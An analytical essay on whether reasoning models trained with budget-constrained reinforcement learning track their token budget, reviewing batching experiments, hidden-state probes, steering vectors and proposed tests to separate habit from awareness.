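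| Problems per prompt | BCR, whole response | JustRL, whole response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,868–3,173 | 3,099–8,482 |
| 2 | 2,580–4,742 | 4,066–14,990 |
| 3 | 3,189–4,584 | 7,632–16,287 |
| 4 | 3,512–4,744 | 7,828–18,472 |
| 5 | 4,130–5,255 | 11,025–22,920 |

JustRL's responses get much longer as problems are added. The trained model's responses level off at about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, close to the 5,120-token cap used in training and far below the 32,768 tokens available in the test.

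The model therefore shortened its reasoning even though the token limit didn't require it. Five AIME problems at its usual single-problem length would have taken about 15,900 tokens, less than half the limit. The model used about 4,650, left some 28,000 unused, and solved half as many problems. More tokens might not have recovered all of the lost accuracy, because working on five problems in one response could be harder for other reasons.

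One explanation is that the model learned roughly how long a whole response could safely be and still keeps to that length. The MATH-500 results fit this only loosely. Two problems at the single-problem average of 1,868 tokens would take 3,736 tokens, well within the old cap, yet the model shortened its solutions to 1,290 tokens each. It may have learned to leave a wide margin, since some responses run far over the average, or it may write more briefly whenever a prompt contains several problems.

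The trained model uses 40–63% fewer tokens than JustRL even with one problem per prompt, when there is no scarcity. This is the main objection to the claim that the model responds to pressure. The prompt doesn't reveal the limit, so the model can't be adjusting to it, and a habit learned in training is the better explanation.

Yang and colleagues interpret the single-problem results similarly, writing that the model has "internalized a fundamentally more efficient reasoning policy" that persists whatever the format of the test. This is useful to developers because most users ask one question at a time and don't specify a budget. The length of the model's responses also still varies by benchmark. The trained 4B model writes far more on AIME 2025 than on Minerva, as it did before training.

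But an internalised policy is still a habit, even if scarcity produced it. The same paper also claims that the model is aware of resource pressure, and the two claims are in tension because the more completely the brevity carries over to problems where tokens are abundant, the less it depends on pressure.

### The same shortening without BCR

Other models reason less per question when a prompt contains several, without special training. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave two older models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, between one and 15 questions at a time from 13 benchmarks. With 15 questions per prompt, average reasoning per question fell from 2,950 tokens to 710, and accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%.

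Hedging also became rarer. In a single example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "wait" 21 times when it answered five arithmetic puzzles separately and once when it answered them together. A manual count over 500 traces found a smaller drop, of about 60%, in both models' use of rechecking phrases when they answered five questions together.

The pressure in this experiment was partly explicit, because the prompt template included the number of questions to solve and an instruction to plan ahead "to answer cheaply and efficiently". Srivastava and colleagues describe the one-question runs as standard inference, so it is unclear whether those prompts included the same instruction. If they didn't, the instruction could account for part of the difference.

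The published figures also need checking. In 14 of the 16 result columns, the two models' one-question averages have identical decimal places, such as 1,570.80 and 1,470.80 tokens, or 7,559.94 and 7,489.94. Independent measurements would almost never share decimals this often. On one task, DeepSeek-R1's answers average 3.61 tokens, although every answer must begin with a phrase longer than that. The paper explains neither oddity, so the exact savings it reports deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

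Srivastava and colleagues offer three hypotheses for the shortening, which they present as conjectures and not as proven mechanisms:

- Having to answer several questions in one response discourages long reasoning about any of them.
- A brief first answer sets a pattern that the later answers follow.
- The other questions suggest to the model that no single one needs exhaustive work.

They also say the models spend more tokens on the harder questions in a batch, but their token counts come from the metadata for a whole response, which wouldn't show how many tokens went to each question.

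*Reasoning Shift* provides a stronger test with newer models. It compares three conditions on 400 olympiad-level problems: each problem alone, two problems in one prompt, and one problem after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays. Each cell gives accuracy and then average reasoning tokens per problem, with the change in tokens from the first condition in brackets:

| Model | Alone | Two problems | After Shakespeare |
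|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5%, 28,771 | 62.4%, 20,165 (−30%) | 67.8%, 16,415 (−43%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7%, 9,240 | 52.8%, 5,635 (−39%) | 67.0%, 6,252 (−32%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8%, 24,180 | 64.0%, 17,408 (−28%) | 64.0%, 11,876 (−51%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8%, 23,090 | 67.0%, 13,653 (−41%) | 80.3%, 19,879 (−14%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8%, 29,615 | 65.0%, 19,630 (−34%) | 70.8%, 23,380 (−21%) |

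Adding a second problem shortened the reasoning by 28–41% in all five models, which confirms the main effect. But accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points, so these results don't support the idea that putting problems together removes only unnecessary reasoning.

The Shakespeare condition is more informative because the passage requires no answer and so doesn't compete with the problem for output tokens. It still shortened the reasoning in every model, and in Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b it did so more than a second problem did. Lack of space in the context window, the total amount of text a model can process at once, seems unlikely to be the reason. On MATH-500, a few hundred irrelevant tokens, which take up very little of a modern window, were enough to cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%.

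Earlier turns in a conversation can have the same effect. After solving one unrelated problem, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA-Diamond, and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Kimi K2 Thinking, however, wrote slightly more on the olympiad problems after an earlier turn.

*Reasoning Shift* sampled 50 responses to each of 30 problems from two models, with and without the irrelevant text. Accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems, where extra reasoning is most likely to help, so the models were not allocating their reasoning well. In Qwen3-32B, irrelevant text shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12.4% and the reasoning after it by 36.1%, so most of the reduction came from text that could have checked the answer.

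The effect also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning under a cap. In an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, adding a second problem reduced reasoning on MATH-500 from 2,671 tokens to 1,829. These findings make BCR's results with two to five problems hard to interpret. A model that writes less per problem when the prompt contains more problems may be responding to scarcity, but ordinary models do the same when nothing is scarce.

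### Budgets that the model can see

Srivastava and colleagues stated a limit in the prompt, telling models to use no more than 100 tokens in their thinking. On the arithmetic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 still averaged 1,256 reasoning tokens, down from 2,301, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. OpenAI's o1 went from 2,361 tokens to 1,952, and its accuracy dropped from 96% to 45%. Stating a limit evidently doesn't ensure that a model can keep to it. However, 100 tokens was an extreme demand, since even with 15 puzzles in one prompt the models used 171 and 246 tokens per puzzle. A limit of 1,000 would have been a fairer test of whether they can adjust.

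Some later models receive information about how much context space they have left. Anthropic's developer documentation describes Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, as able to track its remaining context window, or "token budget", throughout a conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the model's reasoning, or extended thinking, also counts towards this window.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, summarised its progress and became quicker to settle on a fix as it neared the end of its context window. It also took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even if plenty of room remained. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low.

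Cognition's solution was in effect an informal test with a false budget. The company enabled a context window of one million tokens but still used no more than 200,000, and the model stopped taking shortcuts. This looks much more like a response to perceived scarcity than anything in the BCR papers, because the behaviour changed when the apparent space grew and the usable space did not.

The evidence is informal. Cognition gives no counts of shortcuts under the two settings, and switching on the larger window might have changed something else about how the model ran. Tracking a budget also doesn't guarantee good use of it. The model took shortcuts because its estimate was wrong. Scarcity doesn't always make a model write less, either. Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes and summaries near the end of its window, and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

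### Tests that would separate the explanations

BCR's trained models never see their cap, so changing it at test time is useful mainly as a control. With three problems in every prompt, responses should be the same under hidden caps of 5,120 and 32,768 tokens, except that the lower cap can cut them off sooner. Any other difference would mean that information about the cap was leaking into the prompt. The April paper trained a separate model under each of three caps, so its comparison shows that different caps produce different habits, but not whether one model responds to pressure by behaving differently under different budgets.

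Researchers could test that directly by telling the model that it has 2,000 tokens in some prompts and 20,000 in others, while allowing 32,768 in all of them. A model with a fixed habit would reason for equally long in both cases. If the model did adjust, it might only be following an instruction to be brief, so the test should also include prompts that ask for brevity without giving a number. If it didn't adjust, it might never have learned to connect a stated number with the length of its own output. Training it with caps that vary from prompt to prompt, and stating the cap in half of the prompts, would give it a chance to learn this.

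Irrelevant text offers another test because BCR's cap counts only the tokens that the model generates. If researchers add 2,000 tokens of filler to the prompt, the budget for the answer stays the same. If they insert the same filler at the start of the response, it uses up 2,000 tokens of that budget. The leading explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Stated budget raised from 2,000 to 20,000 | Filler in the prompt | Filler in the response |
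|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit of brevity | No change | No change | No change |
| Reaction to a crowded context | No change | Shorter | Shorter |
| Remembered cap from training | No change | No change | Shorter |
| Use of the present budget | Longer | No change | Shorter, especially when the stated budget is small |

In the tests with one to five problems, the trained model wrote less per problem in larger groups, which is evidence against a completely fixed habit. These tests can't separate the other explanations, because adding problems both crowds the context and leaves less of any remembered cap for each answer. The filler test varies these two things independently. Researchers should also run it on JustRL, so that they can subtract any reaction to filler that existed before BCR.

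Varying the order of the problems would show how the pressure builds up within a response. *REST* (2025), a benchmark that puts several questions in each prompt, places every question once in each position. But it groups consecutive questions from a list, so a question's neighbours change along with its position. For BCR, it would be better to keep the same three problems together and rotate their order (ABC, BCA, CAB).

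The length of the first solution would then be especially informative. If the model writes short answers by imitating earlier ones, it should reason about as much on the first problem as it does when given that problem alone, because there is no earlier answer to imitate. If the presence of other problems shortens the reasoning, the first solution should already be short. A model that tracks a budget should also write less on the third problem when the first two took longer than usual. To test this, researchers could replace the first solution with a long or a short version that reaches the same answer, then compare how much the model writes on the remaining two.

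The 4B model would be a useful second model to test, since it still reasons at length on hard problems and so has more room to adjust. In their follow-up, Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the effects of problem order and of interference between problems, but they don't report any measurements of these effects.

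## What the model represents, and whether that is awareness

Changing a model's budget and measuring how much it writes only shows whether it reacts to scarcity. Budget awareness is a claim about how it reacts, so testing for it requires examining the model's hidden states. Researchers have done this with other models and found signals for response length, reasoning progress and answer correctness.

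### Metacognition and resource-rationality

*Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) summarises Nelson and Narens's 1990 model of metacognition, in which an object level does the cognitive work and a meta level monitors and controls it. For example, a student with an hour for three exam questions might notice that the first has taken 40 minutes and move on for that reason. Noticing the time is monitoring and moving on is control, and together they count as metacognition because the monitoring causes the control. This definition doesn't require conscious experience, so a language model could in principle meet it.

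Resource-rationality is a weaker idea. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) use the term for behaviour that makes good use of limited resources, and it doesn't specify how that behaviour comes about. A student who habitually spends 20 minutes on each question would use the time well in a one-hour exam with three questions, without looking at the clock. BCR rewards models for fitting three solutions under one cap, so it could produce resource-rational behaviour in a model that doesn't monitor how much of the cap it has used.

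Yang and colleagues claim awareness of "resource pressure" in one part of the April paper and of "concurrent task pressure" in another. The second kind of awareness is much easier to achieve, because the prompt shows the model how many problems it has to solve. A representation of that number would be unsurprising and would not show whether the model tracks its tokens.

The paper also says that BCR removes "metacognitive loops", meaning passages such as "wait, let me re-check". In Nelson and Narens's terms, these are the parts of the trace that look most like monitoring. If BCR removed them and still made the model more metacognitive, the monitoring must have moved into the hidden states, where a reader of the trace can't see it.

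### Length that is predictable from the problem

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model's activations already encode the length of its reasoning before it starts writing. They recorded the activations after the model had read a problem from the MATH dataset but before it produced a token. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the number of reasoning tokens. The correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.84 in one distilled Qwen model and above 0.8 across a range of model sizes.

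They conclude that the models plan their reasoning in advance. A correlation of 0.84 means the probe accounts for about 70% of the variation in length, but a correlation that high doesn't require a plan. Hard problems take more tokens, so a probe that detected only difficulty would also predict length quite well.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of such a prediction comes from the wording of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, always guessing the median response length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary reduced the error to 50.5, and a linear probe on the hidden states reduced it to 42.3. The regression, which used only the prompt, therefore achieved half of the probe's improvement.

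Sheng and colleagues also altered the activations. They took the average activation for each of the four harder levels in MATH and subtracted the average for the easiest level. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction and were longer for harder problems. Adding a small multiple of their average during generation lengthened the reasoning. Subtracting it shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, mostly by making the model more likely to produce the marker that ends its reasoning.

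This signal can be decoded, and altering it changes what the model does. But it comes from comparing hard problems with easy ones, so the simplest interpretation is that adding it makes the model treat a problem as harder. This supports a coarse form of adaptive allocation, in which the model writes more when a problem looks difficult. The models in this experiment could do this without BCR, and it doesn't involve a budget.

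Other teams have changed reasoning length with vectors built in different ways. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a direction that separates fast from slow thinking. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) pushes activations towards or away from the states in which reasoning ends. Moderate pushes changed the length fairly smoothly, and the gentler ones changed accuracy by only about 1%, but strong pushes sent the model into loops. If different vectors can all change length, we can't work out what a vector represents from that effect alone.

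### Progress through the reasoning

Eisenstadt and colleagues looked for a signal that changes as a model reasons. They labelled each token in a trace with its relative position, up to 1 at the end, and fitted a linear probe to predict this label from the model's last layer. A token 500 tokens into a trace has a label of 0.5 if the trace ends at 1,000 tokens and 0.05 if it ends at 10,000, so counting tokens isn't enough to predict it. The probe still predicted position well, and the position it predicted often fell when the model started to check its work by another method.

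During generation, the researchers then added the probe's weights, as a vector, to the same last-layer activations. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on problems from MATH-500. Each cell shows the number of correct answers out of all the answers given:

| Token limit | No change | Vector added | Prompt asking for concise work | Vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 36 of 38 | 100 of 106 | 53 of 59 | 148 of 160 |
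| 1,024 | 154 of 156 | 201 of 213 | 211 of 214 | 256 of 290 |
| 2,048 | 278 of 280 | 284 of 296 | 316 of 321 | 300 of 337 |

The vector helped most at the tightest limit, where the unaltered model rarely reached an answer. At the two higher limits, asking the model to be concise produced more correct answers than the vector did. At 1,024 tokens, the share of wrong answers among those given rose from 1.3% to 5.6%, although the paper reports that the error rate did not increase. For a smaller Llama model with a 2,048-token limit, the vector reduced correct answers from 112 to 102.

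Eisenstadt and colleagues argue that the vector is an active control signal in the model's own computation. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the intervention comes after all the attention layers, very close to the output. Let $h$ be the last hidden state, $\theta$ the vector and $\alpha$ its strength, and let $W$ be the matrix that converts hidden states into a score for each possible next token. Ignoring normalisation,

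$$W(h+\alpha\theta)=Wh+\alpha W\theta .$$

The intervention adds the same term $\alpha W\theta$ at every step, so it gives a constant bonus to certain tokens, presumably those common late in a trace, such as the words that introduce a final answer. Such a bonus would shorten the reasoning even if the model never used $\theta$ to regulate anything.

They also say that their two experiments demonstrate monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense. But the researchers did both themselves, monitoring with their probe and controlling with their vector. For metacognition, the model itself would have to connect monitoring to control, as the student does when she looks at the clock and moves on.

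Merzouk and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from similar evidence. Using ordinary instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a probe to estimate how many tokens remained at each point in a response. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the probe's average error was 36.6 tokens. An estimate made at the end of the prompt and then reduced by one per token had an error of 44.0, so the hidden states must gain further information about length during the response.

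In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions without that word. This would be good evidence of monitoring if the estimate rose because the model had noticed a mistake and expected more work. But the researchers acknowledge that the probe might respond to the word itself, since responses that contain "Wait" tend to be longer.

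Altering the signal changed response length here too. Llama averaged 227 tokens on GSM8K, and adding or subtracting the probe's direction at one layer produced averages between 155 and 283. Merzouk and colleagues chose that layer after trying three, and they did not test a random direction for comparison. They conclude that the direction can control length, but they do not conclude that the unaltered model uses it.

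### Whether an answer is right

A model could also save tokens by recognising when it has already found the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split reasoning traces into passages that each contained an intermediate answer. They trained a small neural network to judge from the model's hidden states whether each answer was correct.

The researchers scored the probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe scored 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on a set of logic problems. They also tested whether a probe could judge an answer before the model had written it. On MATH, its accuracy was about 69% halfway through a passage and 79% at the end. These accuracies are less impressive than they sound, because about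 77% of that model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so a probe that called every answer right would be about 77% accurate.

Zhang and colleagues then stopped the reasoning as soon as an intermediate answer scored high enough. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH went from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% with no loss of accuracy. They did not alter the hidden states, so the experiment shows that an outside program can decode and use the correctness signal, but not that the signal influences the model. They conclude that the models fail to exploit it.

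Training under a cap might teach a model to use this signal, or it might only teach the model to stop sooner. Both changes would shorten the traces, but only the first would be adaptive. To tell them apart, researchers could run the probe on a model before and after BCR and record how often the model stops after answers the probe scores as doubtful and after those it scores as safe. Suppose the starting model stops after 10% of doubtful answers and 30% of safe ones. If BCR taught it to use the signal, the figures might become 10% and 70%. If it only learned to stop sooner, they might become 40% and 60%.

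Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, conclude that it does. Their evidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its output. Their search method develops several reasoning traces at once, rather than sampling one, and repeatedly keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token. It stops when the marker that ends the reasoning appears among the likely next tokens.

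On 100 problems from MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84% with ordinary sampling, using an average of 3,419 tokens. Searching with four candidates raised accuracy to 92% and reduced the average to 2,609 tokens. When the search ranked candidates only by the probability of their latest token, the average fell further, to 2,129 tokens, but accuracy dropped to 79%. With larger searches based on the whole trace, the end marker was consistently the top-ranked token when it appeared.

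These results suggest that the model gives high probability to some short, correct solutions that ordinary sampling often misses. This fits the April paper's idea that training brings out an ability the model already has. But the search program compares candidates and chooses between them, which the model doesn't do when it writes a single trace. So "knowing when to stop" describes the model and the search program together better than it describes the model alone.

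In ordinary use, models evidently keep reasoning after they find the right answer. *DyCon* (2026) includes Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the 4B model BCR started from. The paper used a language model to find the first step containing the correct answer, which came 43% of the way through the median trace. The model may not have been confident in the answer by then, so some of the remaining steps could have been worthwhile.

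*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses a probe to separate provisional guesses from final ones as the model writes. Its title calls some written reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning it has no effect on the answer. If a model can keep writing doubts after its answer is fixed, the trace is not a reliable record of what it is computing. We therefore can't tell whether a model is aware of its budget just from whether its trace mentions running out of space.

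### Remaining length is not remaining budget

None of these signals represents the remaining budget. The closest is the number of tokens left in the response, which is a different quantity. A response that is 3,000 tokens long and will end at 4,000 has a remaining length of 1,000 tokens, but its remaining budget is 2,120 tokens under a cap of 5,120 and 29,768 under a cap of 32,768. If a model always wrote 4,000 tokens, its remaining length at that point would be the same under both caps, and a probe might read that length accurately from the hidden states.

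Merzouk and colleagues also excluded every response that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens. This was sensible for their purpose, because a response cut off at the limit has no natural length to predict. But it means their data include no cases in which the budget ran out.

A probe for remaining budget could easily mislead, too. If the cap is $B$ and the model has written $t$ tokens, the remaining budget is

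$$b_t=B-t .$$

BCR kept $B$ constant throughout each run, so a linear probe could recover $b_t$ exactly from any hidden state that encodes the position $t$, by subtracting $t$ from a constant. Language models need information about position for many other purposes, so a successful probe on a BCR-trained model would be almost no evidence of budget awareness.

Varying the cap and stating it in the prompt would only partly solve this. A model might encode the stated number in one place and its position in another without combining them, and a linear probe could still subtract one from the other. Researchers would have to alter the signal to find out whether the model uses the difference.

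A signal that the reasoning won't finish at all might be more relevant to scarcity. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) looks for one in the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. However, it uses greedy decoding, and Pipis and colleagues found that the same model looped in 49% of its responses when decoded this way. A probe trained on such traces may mostly learn to recognise loops.

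Length can also depend on something much simpler than a plan or a budget, such as the first word of the response. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) finds that reasoning tends to be long when it starts with "Okay" or "Alright" and short when it starts with "To" or "First". It tests whether the first word continues to affect length by swapping that word and keeping the next 50 to 200 tokens the same. BCR might have shortened reasoning partly by changing how the model opens its responses. Researchers could easily check this by counting the first words before and after training, then making both versions of the model start with the same word.

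### What the arguments assume

Each of the main arguments for and against awareness needs an additional premise, and most of those premises are doubtful:

| Argument | Premise it needs | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| For: the model's behaviour fits the incentive | Only a model that represents its budget would behave this way | A fixed habit can fit the incentive too |
| For: the model writes less per problem when the prompt contains more of them | Scarcity of tokens causes the change | Models without BCR do the same, even when the extra text needs no answer |
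| For: models contain usable signals | BCR connected these signals to the length of the reasoning | The evidence comes from other models and concerns difficulty, progress and correctness |
| Against: selection by reward is enough to explain the brevity | A sufficient explanation leaves no room for awareness | Selection could also favour a model that tracks its budget |
| Against: the prompt never states the cap | A model can represent only a limit that it has been told | Training could teach it a constant limit |
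| Against: the model stays brief when tokens are plentiful | More reasoning would have improved its answers | On some problems it would not |

The April paper describes efficiency as "naturally selected as a consequence of resource competition". This explains where the behaviour comes from, but not what the model computes. Selection could produce either a fixed habit or a mechanism that tracks a budget, depending on how much reward each brings.

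BCR did somewhat reward models for tracking their token use. Suppose a model's first two solutions are correct and take 4,000 tokens together, and it habitually uses 1,700 on the third. It would hit the 5,120-token cap and score 1.33. A model that tracked its token use could stop the third solution after 1,000 tokens and give its best guess, scoring 2.33 if the guess was wrong and 3.00 if it was right. If the first two solutions had taken only 2,000 tokens, both models could have finished normally.

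But this advantage exists only when responses come close to the cap. After the first 50 steps, nearly all rollouts were probably finishing within it, so a more complicated ability to track tokens would have earned little extra reward. This makes a habit more likely, though it doesn't rule out tracking.

A model could learn the cap through its rewards and combine it with information about its position, so the cap's absence from the prompt doesn't rule out that the model represents a budget. That budget would be the one it had in training, whatever limit applied now. The 1.5B model's responses to several problems would fit this explanation, but the 4B model's long answers to single AIME problems are harder to explain this way.

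When a model shortens its reasoning despite having plenty of tokens left, that counts against awareness of its budget only if it left out useful reasoning. Even a model that knew it had 30,000 tokens left would have no reason to use them on a problem it had already solved. The shorter reasoning is therefore some evidence against awareness in the 1.5B model, which lost accuracy on MATH-500, but little evidence against it in the 4B model, whose scores didn't fall on any of the original five benchmarks.

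On balance, a learned habit is the better explanation for now, because it needs fewer assumptions and fits the evidence offered for awareness about equally well. But nobody has shown that BCR-trained models lack a budget signal, so awareness remains possible but unproven.

### What would justify the word

To justify the word "awareness", researchers would need to find a representation of the remaining budget that predicts reasoning length, changes that length when they alter it, and still does both for limits not used in training.

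Researchers looking for a budget signal should first try their method on a model that is known to respond to a stated limit. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer correctly and keep to a length given in the prompt. The reward explicitly included length, so this model can't show what implicit pressure produces. But it has to use the stated number somehow, so if the method found no budget signal in it, failing to find one after BCR would mean little.

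The next step would be to train a model with BCR, varying the token cap between prompts and stating it in each one. Researchers could then compare the model's hidden states at the same position on the same problem, say after 500 tokens, under caps of 2,000 and 20,000. Position and difficulty couldn't explain any difference between those states. If the difference represents the cap, it should also predict how much more the model writes.

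To test whether the model uses the signal, they could copy it from the run with 20,000 tokens into the run with 2,000, while leaving the prompt unchanged. If $L$ is the average length of the reasoning, the share of the budget's effect that the copied signal reproduces is

$$\frac{L_{\text{copied}}-L_{2{,}000}}{L_{20{,}000}-L_{2{,}000}} .$$

For example, if the model averages 1,500 tokens with the small budget, 6,000 with the large one and 5,000 with the copied signal, the signal reproduces 3,500 of the 4,500-token difference, a share of 78%. A random vector of the same size should have little effect. The copied signal also should not make the model treat the problem as harder, because the difficulty vector that Sheng and colleagues found can lengthen reasoning too. Removing the signal should make the model stop adjusting to the stated limit.

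Testing the model on token limits not used in training would guard against memorised responses to particular numbers. If training used limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the tests should include 5,000 and 20,000. A model that had learned only a short style and a long style would probably use one of the two, whereas a model that tracks its budget should write an intermediate amount at 5,000 when the problem benefits from it.

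The model's statements could provide supporting evidence. A researcher could ask it how many tokens it had left, then ask again after altering the internal signal. If its answer changed in line with the signal, the answer would depend on the same representation as its behaviour. A correct answer alone would be much weaker evidence, since the model might just subtract its approximate position from the number in the prompt.

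No published study appears to have run this test on a model trained under implicit length pressure, and both BCR papers base their claims on outputs and training curves. The three 1.5B models that Yang and colleagues trained under caps of 4,096, 5,120 and 6,144 tokens would be an easy place to start. Researchers could give all three the same prompts, each containing several problems, and record where in the response the outputs begin to differ. The differences should appear from the first solution if each model learned its own general level of brevity, but should be largest late in the response if each learned its specific cap. By that point, the model trained with 4,096 tokens would have almost none left, while the one trained with 6,144 would still have about 2,000.
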